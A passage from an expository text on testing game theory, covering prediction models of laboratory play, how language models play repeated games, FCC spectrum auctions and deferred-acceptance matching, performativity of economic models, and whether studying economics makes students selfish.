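Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it shrank to low levels with experience, as the theory predicts. It stayed at about 20% in the two cases where it passed the equilibrium test but failed the even-odds test. Passing both tests did not guarantee cooperation either, since it reached only 35% in one such case. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many such experiments and concluded that cooperation is common only when it is very robust to doubts about the partner. This finding gives economists an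 empirical way to narrow the many outcomes the folk theorem allows, although it does not follow from Nash's definition.

### How much behavior each model captures

A model can predict play better than Nash equilibrium and still miss much of what is predictable. A model's completeness is the share of the possible improvement over random guessing that it achieves. In *Predicting and Understanding Initial Play*, Fudenberg and Liang (2019) tried to predict the most popular choice in 86 laboratory games with three options per player, where random guessing succeeds a third of the time. Picking an action that belongs to a Nash equilibrium succeeded in 42% of the games, a completeness of 13%, and level 1 succeeded in 72%, a completeness of 58%.

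A simple machine-learning method did even better, and Fudenberg and Liang looked at the games where it succeeded and level 1 failed. In each, people preferred an action that paid almost as much on average as the level-1 choice but had a less variable payoff. Adding some risk aversion to level 1 raised its success rate to 79%, and this version reached 92% in 200 games with random payoffs.

They then had an algorithm pick 200 new games in which they expected the level-1 model to fail, and the model's success rate fell to 38%. In these games, people often aimed for the equilibrium that was best for both players, and a rule that predicted this was right 65% of the time. A model's rank therefore depends heavily on who chose the games. This matters to experimenters as well as theorists, since many games became famous because Nash's prediction fails in them.

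In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) generated 2,416 games with two options per player instead of hand-picking examples. In these games, 4,673 people made 93,460 choices. The researchers measured each model's completeness against a neural network trained on the same data, which they treated as the ceiling. Nash equilibrium reached 22%, and a level-1 model with noisy choice and risk aversion reached 82%. When they let the amount of noise and the depth of reasoning vary from game to game, the model reached 97%. People's choices were noisier in games that needed more steps of reasoning or harder comparisons. In 500 new games, people answered more slowly and less confidently when the same measure of difficulty was higher.

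The 22% figure overstates the accuracy of Nash's theory in one respect, because it reflects only how well the predictions correlate with the choices. In their 2024 preprint, Zhu and colleagues also measured the size of the errors, and by that standard Nash equilibrium did worse than random guessing, mainly because it often predicts that everyone will choose the same option. In other respects, the test put the theory at a disadvantage. Subjects played each game once without feedback, so they could not learn, and the study left out games whose only equilibrium is mixed, the kind that tennis players and penalty takers play well.

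### Language models at the same games

In a 2025 study, Elif Akata and colleagues had several language models play ten-round games with two options against one another, simple scripted strategies and people. The models, including GPT-4, which was already old by then, scored well in games like the prisoner's dilemma. But after a partner defected once, GPT-4 defected in every remaining round, even if the partner returned to cooperating. In a game where two players prefer different meeting places, it kept choosing its own favorite and failed to learn a partner's simple pattern of taking turns. It coordinated better, including with people, when it was asked to predict the partner's move before choosing.

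Caroline Wang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin and Google compared how people and newer language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans*, a newsletter article on the work, reports clear differences in their strategies and calls the models' resemblance to people superficial. An economist who used language models as cheap stand-ins for human subjects could therefore misjudge people's levels of reasoning as well as their preferences.

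## Auctions and matching markets, from 1994

In laboratory experiments, players often fail to predict one another, so their play departs from equilibrium. A game's designer can avoid some of this trouble by choosing rules under which players don't need to predict one another. In the 1990s, governments and hospitals began asking economists for such rules.

### What to write on a sealed bid

William Vickrey, an economist at Columbia, proposed a sealed-bid auction in his 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Vickrey showed that bidders should bid exactly what the item is worth to them. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to Paula. Her bid affects whether she wins, but not what she pays if she does. Bidding $90 instead of $100 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $90 and $100, in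 which case she loses a painting she could have bought at a profit. Bidding $110 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $100 and $110, in which case she pays more than the painting is worth to her. Economists call a mechanism like this strategy-proof, because telling the truth is a best choice whatever the others do.

In an ordinary sealed-bid auction the winner pays her own bid, so Paula has to bid less than $100 to gain anything. How much less depends on her rivals. Suppose she has one rival, and each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the rival bids half his value, a bid of *b* wins whenever his value is below 2*b*, which has probability 2*b*/100. With a value of *v*, Paula's average gain is

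(*v* − *b*) × 2*b*/100.

Since *v* − *b* and *b* always add up to *v*, their product is largest when they are equal, so she should bid *v*/2. Bidding half is the best reply to a rival who bids half, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. With *N* bidders, the same reasoning gives a bid of (*N* − 1)/*N* of the value. Vickrey assumed that bidders draw their values from a probability distribution that everyone knows, six years before Harsanyi generalized the approach.

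The seller earns the same on average in both auctions. In the first-price auction the winner pays half the higher value, which averages 66.7, so the average price is 33.3. In the second-price auction the winner pays the lower value, which also averages 33.3, although the price varies more from sale to sale.

Roger Myerson showed in 1981 how far this "revenue equivalence" extends. Let *P*(*v*) be the chance that a bidder with value *v* wins, and *U*(*v*) her average gain. A bidder whose value is one dollar higher could bid as if it were *v*, and the object would be worth a dollar more to her whenever she won, so her average gain must be at least *U*(*v*) + *P*(*v*). A bidder could also imitate someone with a slightly higher value, so in equilibrium the average gain must rise with value at exactly the rate *P*(*v*). Two auctions that both give the object to whoever values it most have the same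 *P*. If the bidder with the lowest value also gains nothing in either, each bidder's average gain is the same in both auctions, and so is the seller's.

The argument assumes that bidders care only about their average gains and that their values are drawn independently from the same distribution. Vickrey had already given examples showing that when bidders differ, either format can earn more.

The revelation principle of the 1970s implies that some truthful mechanism must reproduce the results of the first-price auction. Here, the auctioneer would promise to bid half of each person's reported value on their behalf, which makes telling the truth an equilibrium. This is impractical for a real sale because the auctioneer must know the distribution of values and the bidders must trust the promise.

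Vickrey also saw that a seller who knew the top bid could submit a false bid just below it to raise the price, so he suggested that a trustworthy third party hold the envelopes. According to Lucking-Reiley's *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (2000), stamp dealers had already used this auction format in the nineteenth century.

### The airwaves go on sale

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to give away radio licenses, first through hearings that compared applicants and later by lottery. The British economist Ronald Coase had argued in 1959 that it should sell them, and in 1993 Congress told it to start. By then theorists understood the sale of a single object well, but the FCC had thousands of licenses, and a license for one region is often worth more to a company that also holds the neighboring one.

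The textbook extension of Vickrey's auction to many objects allocates them to maximize their total value to the bidders, and charges each winner the loss that his or her presence causes the others. It is strategy-proof, but it can fail badly. *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), written by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences for the Nobel Prize that Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson shared, repeats an example. A national company will pay 2 for licenses A and B together and nothing for either alone. A regional company will pay 1 for the pair. If both bid honestly, the national company wins and pays 1. But the regional company can bid 2 for A under its own name and 2 for B under a false one. It then wins both and pays nothing, because removing either of its identities would leave the other bidders no better off.

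The FCC based its design on two proposals, one by Milgrom and Wilson and the other by Preston McAfee. All the licenses are on sale at once. In each round, companies may raise the bid on any license, and the FCC then announces the leading bids. Bidding stays open on every license until it has stopped on all of them, so a company that is outbid in one region can bid on another, or stop bidding on a neighboring region that is no longer worth the price.

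A company in such an auction would like to hide its interest and watch the others bid, but the activity rule prevents this. Each license is worth a number of points, and a company that does not bid on licenses worth enough points in a round loses the right to bid on as many points in later rounds.

Theory contributed mainly by explaining why bidding should be open. When several companies estimate the same uncertain value, the one with the highest estimate tends to win and to have overestimated. Economists call this the winner's curse. Bidders who fear it bid cautiously, but they have less to fear if they can see others still bidding at a high price. Theory gave much less guidance on whether the design would work with many interrelated licenses, and in the Academy's view the designers had to rely partly on intuition. Charles Plott's group at the California Institute of Technology provided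 some evidence by paying students to bid in small versions of the sale. The group found that simultaneous bidding allocated licenses better than selling them one after another, and it tested the FCC's software for faults.

A known weakness of the design is that nobody can bid for a package of items. A company that needs both A and B may win A at a price that makes sense only if it also wins B, then lose B.

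### What the sales raised, and what was paid

The first auction, of ten nationwide paging licenses in July 1994, raised $617 million. The first large one, for mobile phone licenses, ended in March 1995 at about $7 billion. The Academy's paper puts revenue from "the 1994 FCC spectrum auctions" at some $20 billion, twice the forecast. That total makes sense only if it includes the C-block sale that closed in May 1996, and much of the C-block money was never paid.

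Congress wanted small businesses to have a share of the airwaves, so the FCC reserved the C block for them. Winners got a discount, put down 10%, and could pay the rest over ten years at low interest. They bid about $10 billion, more than twice as much per resident as the large companies had paid a year earlier. On those terms a license was close to an option, because a company could keep it if its value rose and walk away if it fell, losing only the deposit. Values did fall, and NextWave, which had bid $4.7 billion for 63 licenses, went bankrupt in 1998. The FCC took the licenses back and resold them in 2001 for about $16 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that the agency had no right to cancel them. The bidding rules worked as designed, but the credit terms were a mistake, and the auction models had left them out by assuming that winners pay.

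From March 2016 to March 2017, the FCC ran an auction to buy airwaves from television stations and sell them to phone companies. It offered each station a price to go off the air and lowered that price round by round. A station could leave the auction at any time and keep broadcasting. After each departure, software checked whether the stations staying on the air would fit into fewer channels without interfering with one another, a problem with more than a million constraints. Once there was no room for a particular station to return, its price froze and the FCC bought it out. In the first stage, the stations' prices totaled $86 billion but phone companies offered $23 billion, so the FCC tried again three times, with less spectrum each time. It finally paid $10.1 billion to clear 14 channels and sold 70 megahertz for $19.8 billion. About 95% of stations stayed on the air.

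Defaults have also remained a problem. In June 2026 the FCC sold 200 licenses in the AWS-3 band that had sat unused since a 2014 auction because bidders had defaulted or withdrawn. The satellite television company Dish had won many of them, according to Winslow (2026), *FCC Raises $3.5 Billion in AWS-3 Wireless Auction*. The FCC's closing notice, *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026), gives the total as $3,572,889,200 in gross bids from seven winners. Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction* lists what each paid. Verizon paid $3.16 billion, or 89% of the total, for 82 licenses, while T-Mobile paid $278 million for 102.

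A winner who fails to pay must now make up the difference if the license later sells for less, and must also pay a percentage of the lower of the two bids. That percentage was 20 in the AWS-3 auction, compared with 3 in some early auctions. The resale in June raised enough that Dish owes nothing for a shortfall.

The next large sale, of 160 megahertz in the upper C-band, starts on April 27, 2027. Congress has set a deadline of July 4, 2027. Satellite companies now use the band, and they estimate that moving will cost $4.33 billion (Neenan 2026, *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule*). The FCC's July 2026 plan, *Auction of Flexible-Use Licenses in the Upper C-band*, divides the country into 406 areas with eight identical blocks in each. The FCC names a price per block, companies say how many they want, and the price rises wherever they ask for more than eight. A second phase settles who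 gets which frequencies. Under the proposed activity rule, a company must bid on at least 95% of the points it is entitled to or lose some of them.

### Doctors and hospitals

Some markets cannot use prices to decide who gets what. A hospital does not hire the trainee doctor who will accept the lowest salary, and public schools do not sell places. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley asked whether one could always find a stable matching between two groups, such as doctors and hospitals, meaning one in which no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the matches they got.

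Their procedure, deferred acceptance, is short enough to run by hand. Here are three invented doctors and three hospitals with one post each.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | City | Harbor | Valley |
| Milo | City | Valley | Harbor |
| Nora | Harbor | City | Valley |
| City | Nora | Lena | Milo |
| Harbor | Lena | Milo | Nora |
| Valley | Milo | Lena | Nora |

Each doctor applies to his or her first choice. Lena and Milo apply to City, which keeps Lena's application and rejects Milo's. Nora applies to Harbor, which keeps hers. These decisions are provisional, because a hospital may drop an applicant if one it prefers applies later. Milo then applies to Valley, which keeps his application. Every doctor now has a post, so the procedure ends with Lena at City, Nora at Harbor and Milo at Valley.

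The result is always stable. If a doctor prefers another hospital to the one she ended up with, she must have applied there and been turned down for someone the hospital preferred, and a hospital replaces a doctor only with one it prefers. For example, Milo would rather be at City, but City prefers Lena to him.

The matching can depend on which side applies. If the hospitals make the offers, City approaches Nora, Harbor approaches Lena and Valley approaches Milo. All three accept, since nobody has another offer. This matching is also stable, but Lena and Nora now have their second choices and City and Harbor have their first. Gale and Shapley proved that the applying side always gets the stable matching that is best for each of its members.

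Ranking truthfully is a best choice only for the side that applies. Suppose the doctors apply and City falsely ranks Milo above Lena. City rejects Lena, who applies to Harbor, and Harbor drops Nora for her. Nora then applies to City, which drops Milo and so gets its true favorite by lying. In 1982 the American economist Alvin Roth proved that no mechanism that always gives a stable matching can make truthful ranking a best choice for everyone on both sides.

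Two years later Roth discovered that American hospitals had been using a procedure equivalent to the hospital-offering version since the early 1950s, about a decade before Gale and Shapley published. Competition for interns had pushed hospitals to hire students up to two years before they graduated. After the medical schools ended this practice, hospitals began making offers that expired within hours. In 1951 the hospitals agreed to a central match. Its first version could leave a student worse off for listing an ambitious first choice, and students protested until the organizers changed it. More than 95% of students and hospitals soon took part voluntarily.

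Theorists did not invent the American medical match, but theory can explain why it lasted. Roth compared it with regional matches for new doctors in Britain. The stable ones in Edinburgh and Cardiff survived, while unstable ones in Birmingham, Newcastle and Sheffield collapsed as doctors and consultants made deals before the match. Two other unstable schemes survived, at Cambridge and the London Hospital, but both were small enough that social pressure may have held them together.

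By the 1990s students suspected that the American match favored hospitals, and couples who wanted jobs in the same city were leaving it. Roth and Elliott Peranson designed a version in which applicants apply and couples can list pairs of jobs. With couples a stable matching may not exist, so no theorem guaranteed that the new procedure would find one. It went into use in 1998, for more than 20,000 posts a year, and has almost always found a stable matching. When Roth and Peranson ran it on earlier years' lists, only about one applicant in a thousand got a different job. In a real market where each person lists only a few hospitals, the stable matching is nearly the same whichever side applies, although the choice made a large difference to Lena and Nora.

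### Schools and kidneys

New York City adopted a form of deferred acceptance for its high schools in 2003. Before that, some students received several offers while many others received none, and about 30,000 a year ended up at a school they had not listed. That number fell to about 3,000 in the first year of the new system. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Nikhil Agarwal and Parag Pathak estimated in 2017 that most of the gain came from processing all applications together and making each student one offer, and that further changes to the algorithm would matter much less.

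Requiring stability also rules out some improvements for students. In one year, more than 4,000 New York students could have had a school they preferred without making any other student worse off, but only if someone with higher priority at that school had been passed over.

Boston changed its school assignment system in 2005 so that parents could rank schools honestly. The old system filled each school with children who had listed it first before considering anyone else, so a family that listed a popular school first and did not get in could find its second choice already full. Experienced parents knew this and listed a safer school first, and parents who did not know it lost places to them.

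Many kidney patients have a relative who is willing to donate but has the wrong blood type. Two such pairs can trade, with each donor giving to the other's patient. Felix Rapaport, a surgeon, suggested this in 1986, and South Korean hospitals carried out exchanges from 1991. In 2004, Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver worked out how to organize many pairs at once. Surgeons rejected their first proposal, which allowed long cycles of trades, because nobody can be held to a promise to donate, so all the operations in a cycle must happen at the same time. The economists then showed that cycles of two and three pairs capture most of the benefit. Later, surgeons found that a donor with no particular patient in mind can start a long chain of transplants, because a broken promise then leaves no pair that has given a kidney without receiving one. Exchanges in the United States grew from a handful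 a year in the early 2000s to more than 1,000 in 2019.

### People who lie when truth is best

Many applicants do not report their true preferences under deferred acceptance, even though the theorem shows that misreporting cannot help them. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied the match for graduate psychology programs in Israel, where applicants can list the same program with and without a scholarship. About a fifth ranked the unfunded place above the funded one, or left the funded one out. In a survey of 1,714 American medical students by Alex Rees-Jones, 17% said that they had not listed hospitals in their true order of preference.

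The mistakes usually do little harm, because applicants would not have got most of the misreported places anyway. But the mistakes weaken the argument that a strategy-proof system protects unsophisticated applicants, if those are the applicants who misreport.

John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found in 1987 that laboratory bidders in Vickrey's auction bid about 11% more than the item was worth to them. In a rising-price auction, which is equivalent in theory, bidders soon learned to stop at their value.

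In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li proposed an explanation for why people find the truthful strategy more easily in some auctions than in others. He called a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, whenever a player could first depart from the truthful strategy, the worst outcome of following it is at least as good as the best outcome of departing. If Paula values a painting at $100 and a rising-price auction has reached $80, leaving brings her nothing, and staying in until $100 can do no worse. Past $100, leaving still brings nothing, and staying can only lose her money. She can see this without any idea of what others will do. In a sealed second-price auction, a truthful bid of $100 might bring her nothing and a bid of $110 might win the painting for $5, so she has to go through the possible rival bids case by case to see that $110 is a mistake. In Li's experiments, people made the best choice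 more often when it was obvious in this sense.

The falling-price auction in which the FCC bought television stations has the same property for an owner with a single station. Deferred acceptance does not, and Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that no mechanism that always produces a stable matching does. Hospitals and schools must therefore choose between guaranteed stability and a system in which anyone can see that honest reporting is the best strategy.

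### Entry, collusion and lobbying

The British economist Paul Klemperer argued in 2002 that auction theorists had concentrated on the wrong things. In his view, the outcome of a real auction depends on whether enough bidders take part and whether they collude, and both are matters of elementary economics.

His evidence includes bids from an American auction in 1996, in which US West was competing with a smaller company, McLeod, for license number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in round thousands, but US West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licenses in Iowa that McLeod had been about to win. McLeod understood the message and stopped bidding for Rochester. Theorists had recommended open rounds to reduce the winner's curse, but the rounds also let companies threaten each other through their bids.

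As further evidence, Klemperer compares European sales of mobile licenses in 2000, which used broadly similar rising-price auctions. Britain, where Klemperer was an adviser, offered five licenses to a market with four existing operators, so one was certain to go to a newcomer. Thirteen companies bid, and the sale raised about 650 euros per resident. The Netherlands offered five licenses to a market with five operators, attracted one weak newcomer, and raised 170 euros per resident. In Switzerland only four companies were left to bid for four licenses, and the sale raised 20. Enthusiasm for telecom shares collapsed during the year, which may explain part of the Swiss result but not the Dutch one, since the Dutch sale came between the British sale and a German one that raised 615.

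This is strong evidence about what matters for revenue, but it hardly counts against game theory itself. Klemperer's argument that weak newcomers stay away because stronger rivals can always outbid them is game theory, though it needs no advanced mathematics. Regulators have responded to such problems, and the FCC now hides bidders' identities until an auction ends. Under its upper C-band plan, companies name quantities at prices the FCC sets and see only total demand, which leaves them little room for coded messages.

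The historians Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah are more skeptical. They point out that most of the theorists who advised on the 1994 design worked for companies that meant to bid. Pacific Bell paid Milgrom and Wilson, and AirTouch paid McAfee. The theorists disagreed about package bidding, among other things, which would have helped companies assembling national networks at the expense of regional ones like Pacific Bell. On their account, the design came out of bargaining among interested companies and the FCC, and each side drew respectable arguments from theory. The consultants then taught their clients how to bid, so the auctions were not a clean test of the theory.

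No one disputes who paid whom, and theory did not identify a single best design, which left room for interests to decide. But the companies hired game theorists because they expected the theorists' arguments to persuade the FCC, and the activity rule solved a problem that every bidder had an incentive to create. According to Lerman Senter's *FCC Sets Procedures, Dates, and Minimum Bids for Full Power FM Auction*, the FCC will still be using simultaneous rounds in February 2027, when it sells 132 permits for FM radio stations. The telephone companies of 1994 have nothing at stake in that market.

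## When models change behaviour, from the 1990s

The telephone companies that bid in the FCC's auctions had hired game theorists to advise them. If their bids fit the theory, one reason may be that they had paid to learn it. Performativity is the effect by which using a theory makes the world more, or less, like the theory. The word comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, for whom an utterance is performative if it does something instead of describing something, as "I promise" does. The French sociologist Michel Callon applied it to economics in 1998, and the Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2006), in *Is Economics Performative?*, sorted the claims into four grades:

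- Generic performativity: traders, regulators or other people use the theory.
- Effective performativity: their use of it changes what happens.
- Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes: the change makes events more like the theory.
- Counterperformativity: the change makes events less like the theory.

The generic kind is almost everywhere. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, remarks that an options exchange, unlike Halley's Comet, exists only because people keep it going. Unsurprisingly, then, economic ideas play some part in it. Only the last two kinds spoil a test of a theory, because they change how well the theory fits.

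### Option prices in Chicago

MacKenzie's main example is a formula for pricing options, which is related to the theory of choice but not part of it. The simplest kind of option gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a set price. In May 1973, a month after the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened, the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the formula for what such an option should cost.

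Suppose a share costs $100 and in a month will be worth either $110 or $90. An option to buy it for $100 will then be worth $10 or nothing. Ignoring interest, someone could instead borrow $45, add $5 of their own and buy half a share. In a month the half share will be worth $55 or $45, so after repaying the loan they will also have $10 or nothing. The option should therefore cost $5 too. If buyers are paying $7, a trader can sell them one, use $5 of that and a $45 loan to buy half a share, and keep $2 whatever happens. Black and Scholes applied the same reasoning to a share price that moves continuously. The argument does not use anyone's utility or the probability that the share will rise. It assumes only that someone will take a riskless profit.

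At first the formula fit market prices badly. Mathew Gladstein, whose brokerage had hired Scholes as an adviser, recalled that options seemed 30 to 40% too expensive on the exchange's first day. The financial economist Mark Rubinstein found that market prices from 1976 to 1978 typically differed from the formula's by about 2%. In 1987 the economist Stephen Ross called option theory the most successful theory in all of economics at explaining data (quoted in MacKenzie 2003, *An Equation And Its Worlds*).

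MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued in *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003) that the Black–Scholes formula helped create the price pattern it described. Black sold traders printed sheets of prices calculated from the formula. Traders bought options that were cheap by the sheets and sold those that were expensive, which pushed prices toward the sheets. The formula also assumes that anyone can borrow and trade shares at no cost, which became closer to true as the market grew.

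The close fit ended with the crash of October 19, 1987, when the main S&P 500 futures contract fell 29% in a day. If shares moved as the formula assumes, with a volatility of 20% a year (about 1.3% a day), a fall of that size would be some 27 standard deviations from the average and should never happen. Since the crash, options that protect against a large fall in the index have cost more than the formula implies. The theory may have helped cause the crash. Some large investors used portfolio insurance, which imitates an option by selling as the market drops, and their selling pushed prices lower. Economists still dispute how much this selling contributed. If it contributed a lot, the crash was a case of counterperformativity, because people using the theory helped produce a jump in prices that the theory rules out.

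The prices of 1976 to 1987 are therefore weak evidence about how people value options without the formula. The opening prices of 1973 are a better test, and the formula failed it. But the later fit was not just a result of the formula's popularity. In *An engine, not a camera* (2006), MacKenzie rejects the "crude claim" that any formula would have come true if important enough people had proposed it. If the sheets in the example had listed $7, everyone who ignored them could have earned $2. People will keep to a prediction they have all learned only if it leaves nobody a reason to depart from it, and Nash's perfect reasoners require the same.

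### Economists and everyone else

The evidence on rational-choice theory itself comes mostly from students. Marwell and Ames (1981), in *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?*, gave people 225 tokens each to divide between two accounts. A token in the private account paid its owner one cent. A token in the group account paid about 2.2 cents, split among 80 people, so its owner got back about 0.03 cents. Each person would earn $4.95 if everyone put all their tokens in the group account, compared with $2.25 if everyone kept them in the private one. But each person earns the most by putting nothing in the group account.

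In eleven experiments, mostly with high school students, people usually gave between 40 and 60% of their tokens. In the twelfth, 32 graduate students of economics gave 20%. More than a third of them refused to say what a fair contribution would be or gave answers too complicated to classify. Their education probably doesn't explain the difference, because they were in their first semester and only two could name the theory behind the experiment. They were also older than the other participants, and probably more of them were men.

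Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, compared economics majors with other students more closely. Their students played a prisoner's dilemma once with each of two people they had just met. Each player got $2 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected, while a lone defector got $3 and the other player nothing. Economics majors defected 60.4% of the time and other students 38.8%. After allowing for sex, year of study and the version of the game, the gap was about 17 percentage points. In a version where players could make unenforceable promises to cooperate, the gap almost vanished, with 28.6% of majors and 25.9% of others defecting.

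These results matter to anyone who tests game theory on student volunteers. A group recruited from economics classes will behave more like the selfish players in textbooks than a group recruited elsewhere. But the chance to make a non-binding promise changed behaviour more than field of study did, so an experiment's design can matter more than who takes part.

### Training or selection

Frank and colleagues asked whether economics courses make people selfish or selfish people choose economics. When promises were not allowed, defection among students in other subjects fell from 53.7% for younger students to 40.2% for older ones, but among economics majors it fell only from 73.7% to 70.0%. The researchers admitted that this was weaker evidence than the gap between economics majors and other students.

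Comparing students before their first lecture can help separate the effect of economics teaching from selection, the tendency of less generous people to choose the subject. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier did this in *Are political economists selfish and indoctrinated?* (2003), using gifts to two social funds at the University of Zurich. According to Quartz's *Economics is making us greedier*, 71% of new economics students gave before any teaching, against 75% of other students. Frey and Meier concluded that selection explained the difference.

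Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues measured how students changed over four intermediate microeconomics courses and compared this with changes among other students. They found no discernible effect on selfishness, or on beliefs about other people's selfishness, whatever the course taught. In a 2021 study of Chinese students on either side of university admission cutoffs, Binkai Chen, Wei Lin and Ao Wang also found no difference in how economics students and others played several games.

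Other results suggest that training has an effect. Ifcher and Zarghamee found that a single short lesson on standard economic assumptions made people's choices more selfish. *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?* (Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler, 2025) analyzed a 2010 experiment with 218 business and social work students, who each decided how much money to give a stranger. In the basic game, business students in their first week were about 11 percentage points more likely than new social work students to give nothing, and those near the end of the degree were about 16 points more likely. Across all the games, Petersen and colleagues attribute roughly half the difference to selection and half to training. However, they compared different people at the two stages, so some of the half attributed to training may come from differences in who stayed to finish the degree.

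The conflict is easier to understand if preferences and beliefs respond differently to studying economics. In a classroom survey of more than 500 students, Espín and coauthors found that first-year economics students already reported being more self-interested than other students. Only older economics students were more likely than other students to expect people to stop working if unemployment benefits rose. This suggests that students arrive with their preferences but learn their view of other people, although Girardi and colleagues found no change in beliefs either.

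Snir, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Large Effects of Small Cues*, argue that students' choices depend about as much on the setting as on the student. They used a question by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which the vice president of a struggling company must decide how many of 196 workers to keep, knowing that profit is highest with 100. Israeli students of economics and business kept about 13 fewer workers than other students, and those in their first week of study chose much as older economics and business students did. Participants who first searched a puzzle for words such as "inflation" and "monopoly" kept about 10 fewer workers than those who searched for neutral words, in both Israel and the United States and whatever they studied. Searching for words such as "solidarity" raised the number by 8 or 9. Nobody earned money from the layoff decision, and many psychology experiments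 using similar cues have failed to replicate, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If it holds up, experimenters who recruit at the end of an economics lecture may get results that partly reflect the lecture's influence on the students.

### The name of the game

A game's name can have a similar effect. In 2004 Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published an experiment in which people played the same repeated prisoner's dilemma under one of two names. Cooperation was 34.6 percentage points higher in the "Community Game" than in the "Wall Street Game", according to a table of such studies in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023). That experiment had 48 players. In 2012 Tore Ellingsen and three colleagues found a gap of 18.5 points among 448 players.

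Game theory describes a game by its players, strategies, information and payoffs. Two games that differ only in title are the same game, so a theorist who predicts one outcome must predict it for both. Ellingsen's team found that the title's effect disappeared when one player moved after seeing the other's choice, and when only one of the two had a choice to make. If the word "community" made people kinder, it should have worked in those cases too, so it seems instead to change what players expect of each other.

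A questionnaire by Frank and colleagues shows why expectations can matter in a prisoner's dilemma, although they shouldn't if players care only about their own money. Of 41 students outside economics, 36 said they would defect against a partner who was certain to defect, but only about 14 would defect against one who was certain to cooperate. At least 22 therefore said they would match their partner's choice. For such people the game is a stag hunt, and the game's title helps them choose between its two equilibria.

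The effect is not reliable. In the table, cooperation was 8.9 points lower in a "Community" game with 52 players than in a "Banker" game, and most comparisons with an unnamed game found no significant difference. The 2023 study itself, with 188 participants in Zurich, found higher contributions under the "Community" label only when the game was repeated. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports higher contributions under "Wall Street", but this difference also disappeared after allowing for the players' beliefs.

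High cooperation in a "Community Game" is therefore poor evidence against Nash's equilibrium, though it does refute the usual extra assumption that the players' utilities are the dollars in the table. To test the equilibrium itself, an experimenter would have to find out what the players want and expect.

### Bidders with tutors

The FCC's designers meant to shape behavior, whereas labels and lessons influence laboratory subjects by accident. The philosopher Francesco Guala compares the FCC auctions to a machine. In his account, rational bidding appears only under special conditions, which the designers used theory and laboratory trials to produce. For example, the activity rule prevented bidders from waiting in silence, and the companies' consultants did the calculations that the theory attributes to bidders.

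Klemperer recounts that before the 1995 sale of mobile licenses, Pacific Telephone hired a prominent auction theorist to give seminars to the rest of the industry about the winner's curse. Pacific Telephone knew the Californian market best, so a rival who outbid it there had probably paid too much, and the seminars gave rivals a reason to bid cautiously. The Los Angeles license sold for $26 per resident, while the Chicago license, which the industry thought less valuable, sold for $31 in an auction that the main local telephone company could not enter. Rivals might have been just as cautious in Los Angeles without the seminars, so the prices do not show how much effect the teaching had.

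*Economics as social engineering? Questioning the performativity thesis* (*Cambridge Journal of Economics*, 2009) argues that the auctions did not make auction theory true in any meaningful way. US West's coded bids support this, since the designers had hoped for competition and US West used its bids to threaten McLeod. Auctions of this kind test whether people can follow the theory's advice when the rules and their tutors help them, but they are much weaker evidence that people would bid that way by themselves.

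### Learning by another name

Some critics think that performativity is a new word for something familiar. Foss (2006), in *Pomo Periscope VI*, objects that its supporters count a successful prediction as performativity and a failed one as counterperformativity, so no result could count against the idea. The objection is fair when supporters apply the label after the event and nobody can say how the theory's use caused the failure. It is less fair to the account of the 1987 crash, because economists can check records of who sold and when.

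*Performativity: Saving Austin from Mackenzie* argues that the literature confuses doing something by saying it with causing it to happen. Saying "I promise" makes a promise, but publishing a formula does not set a price. Traders had to read the formula, believe it and act on it, which is ordinary cause and effect. On this view, some of Chicago's traders learned the prices from a printed sheet, and others might have learned them more slowly by losing money, much as Nash's populations drift toward strategies with higher payoffs.

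Learning describes the options market well, because a trader who ignored the formula left money for others to take. It fits the prisoner's dilemma less well, because two students who have learned to defect earn less than two who have not. Any effect of teaching also seems small compared with that of a promise to cooperate, and several of the better-controlled studies found no effect of teaching.

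How much this matters depends on whether the theory is meant as advice or as description. The subjects in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment who revised their lottery choices to satisfy independence also changed their behaviour because of a theory. Someone who offers expected utility as advice can count them as successes, but someone who offers it as a description has to test it on people who have not yet had the advice. Tennis players are therefore unusually good subjects for testing the minimax theorem, since few of them can have learned to serve by studying game theory.

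## Incomplete preferences, from 2004

In 1962 Robert Aumann called completeness, which requires that a person be able to compare any two options, "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. He wrote that people break the other axioms too, but that this one is hard to accept even as a rule for how people should choose. Karni and Vierø agree in *Comparative Incompleteness* (2022) and give the example of a patient choosing between a treatment that offers 20 more years at 70% quality of life and one that offers 15 at 90%. A sensible patient may be unable to say which is better.

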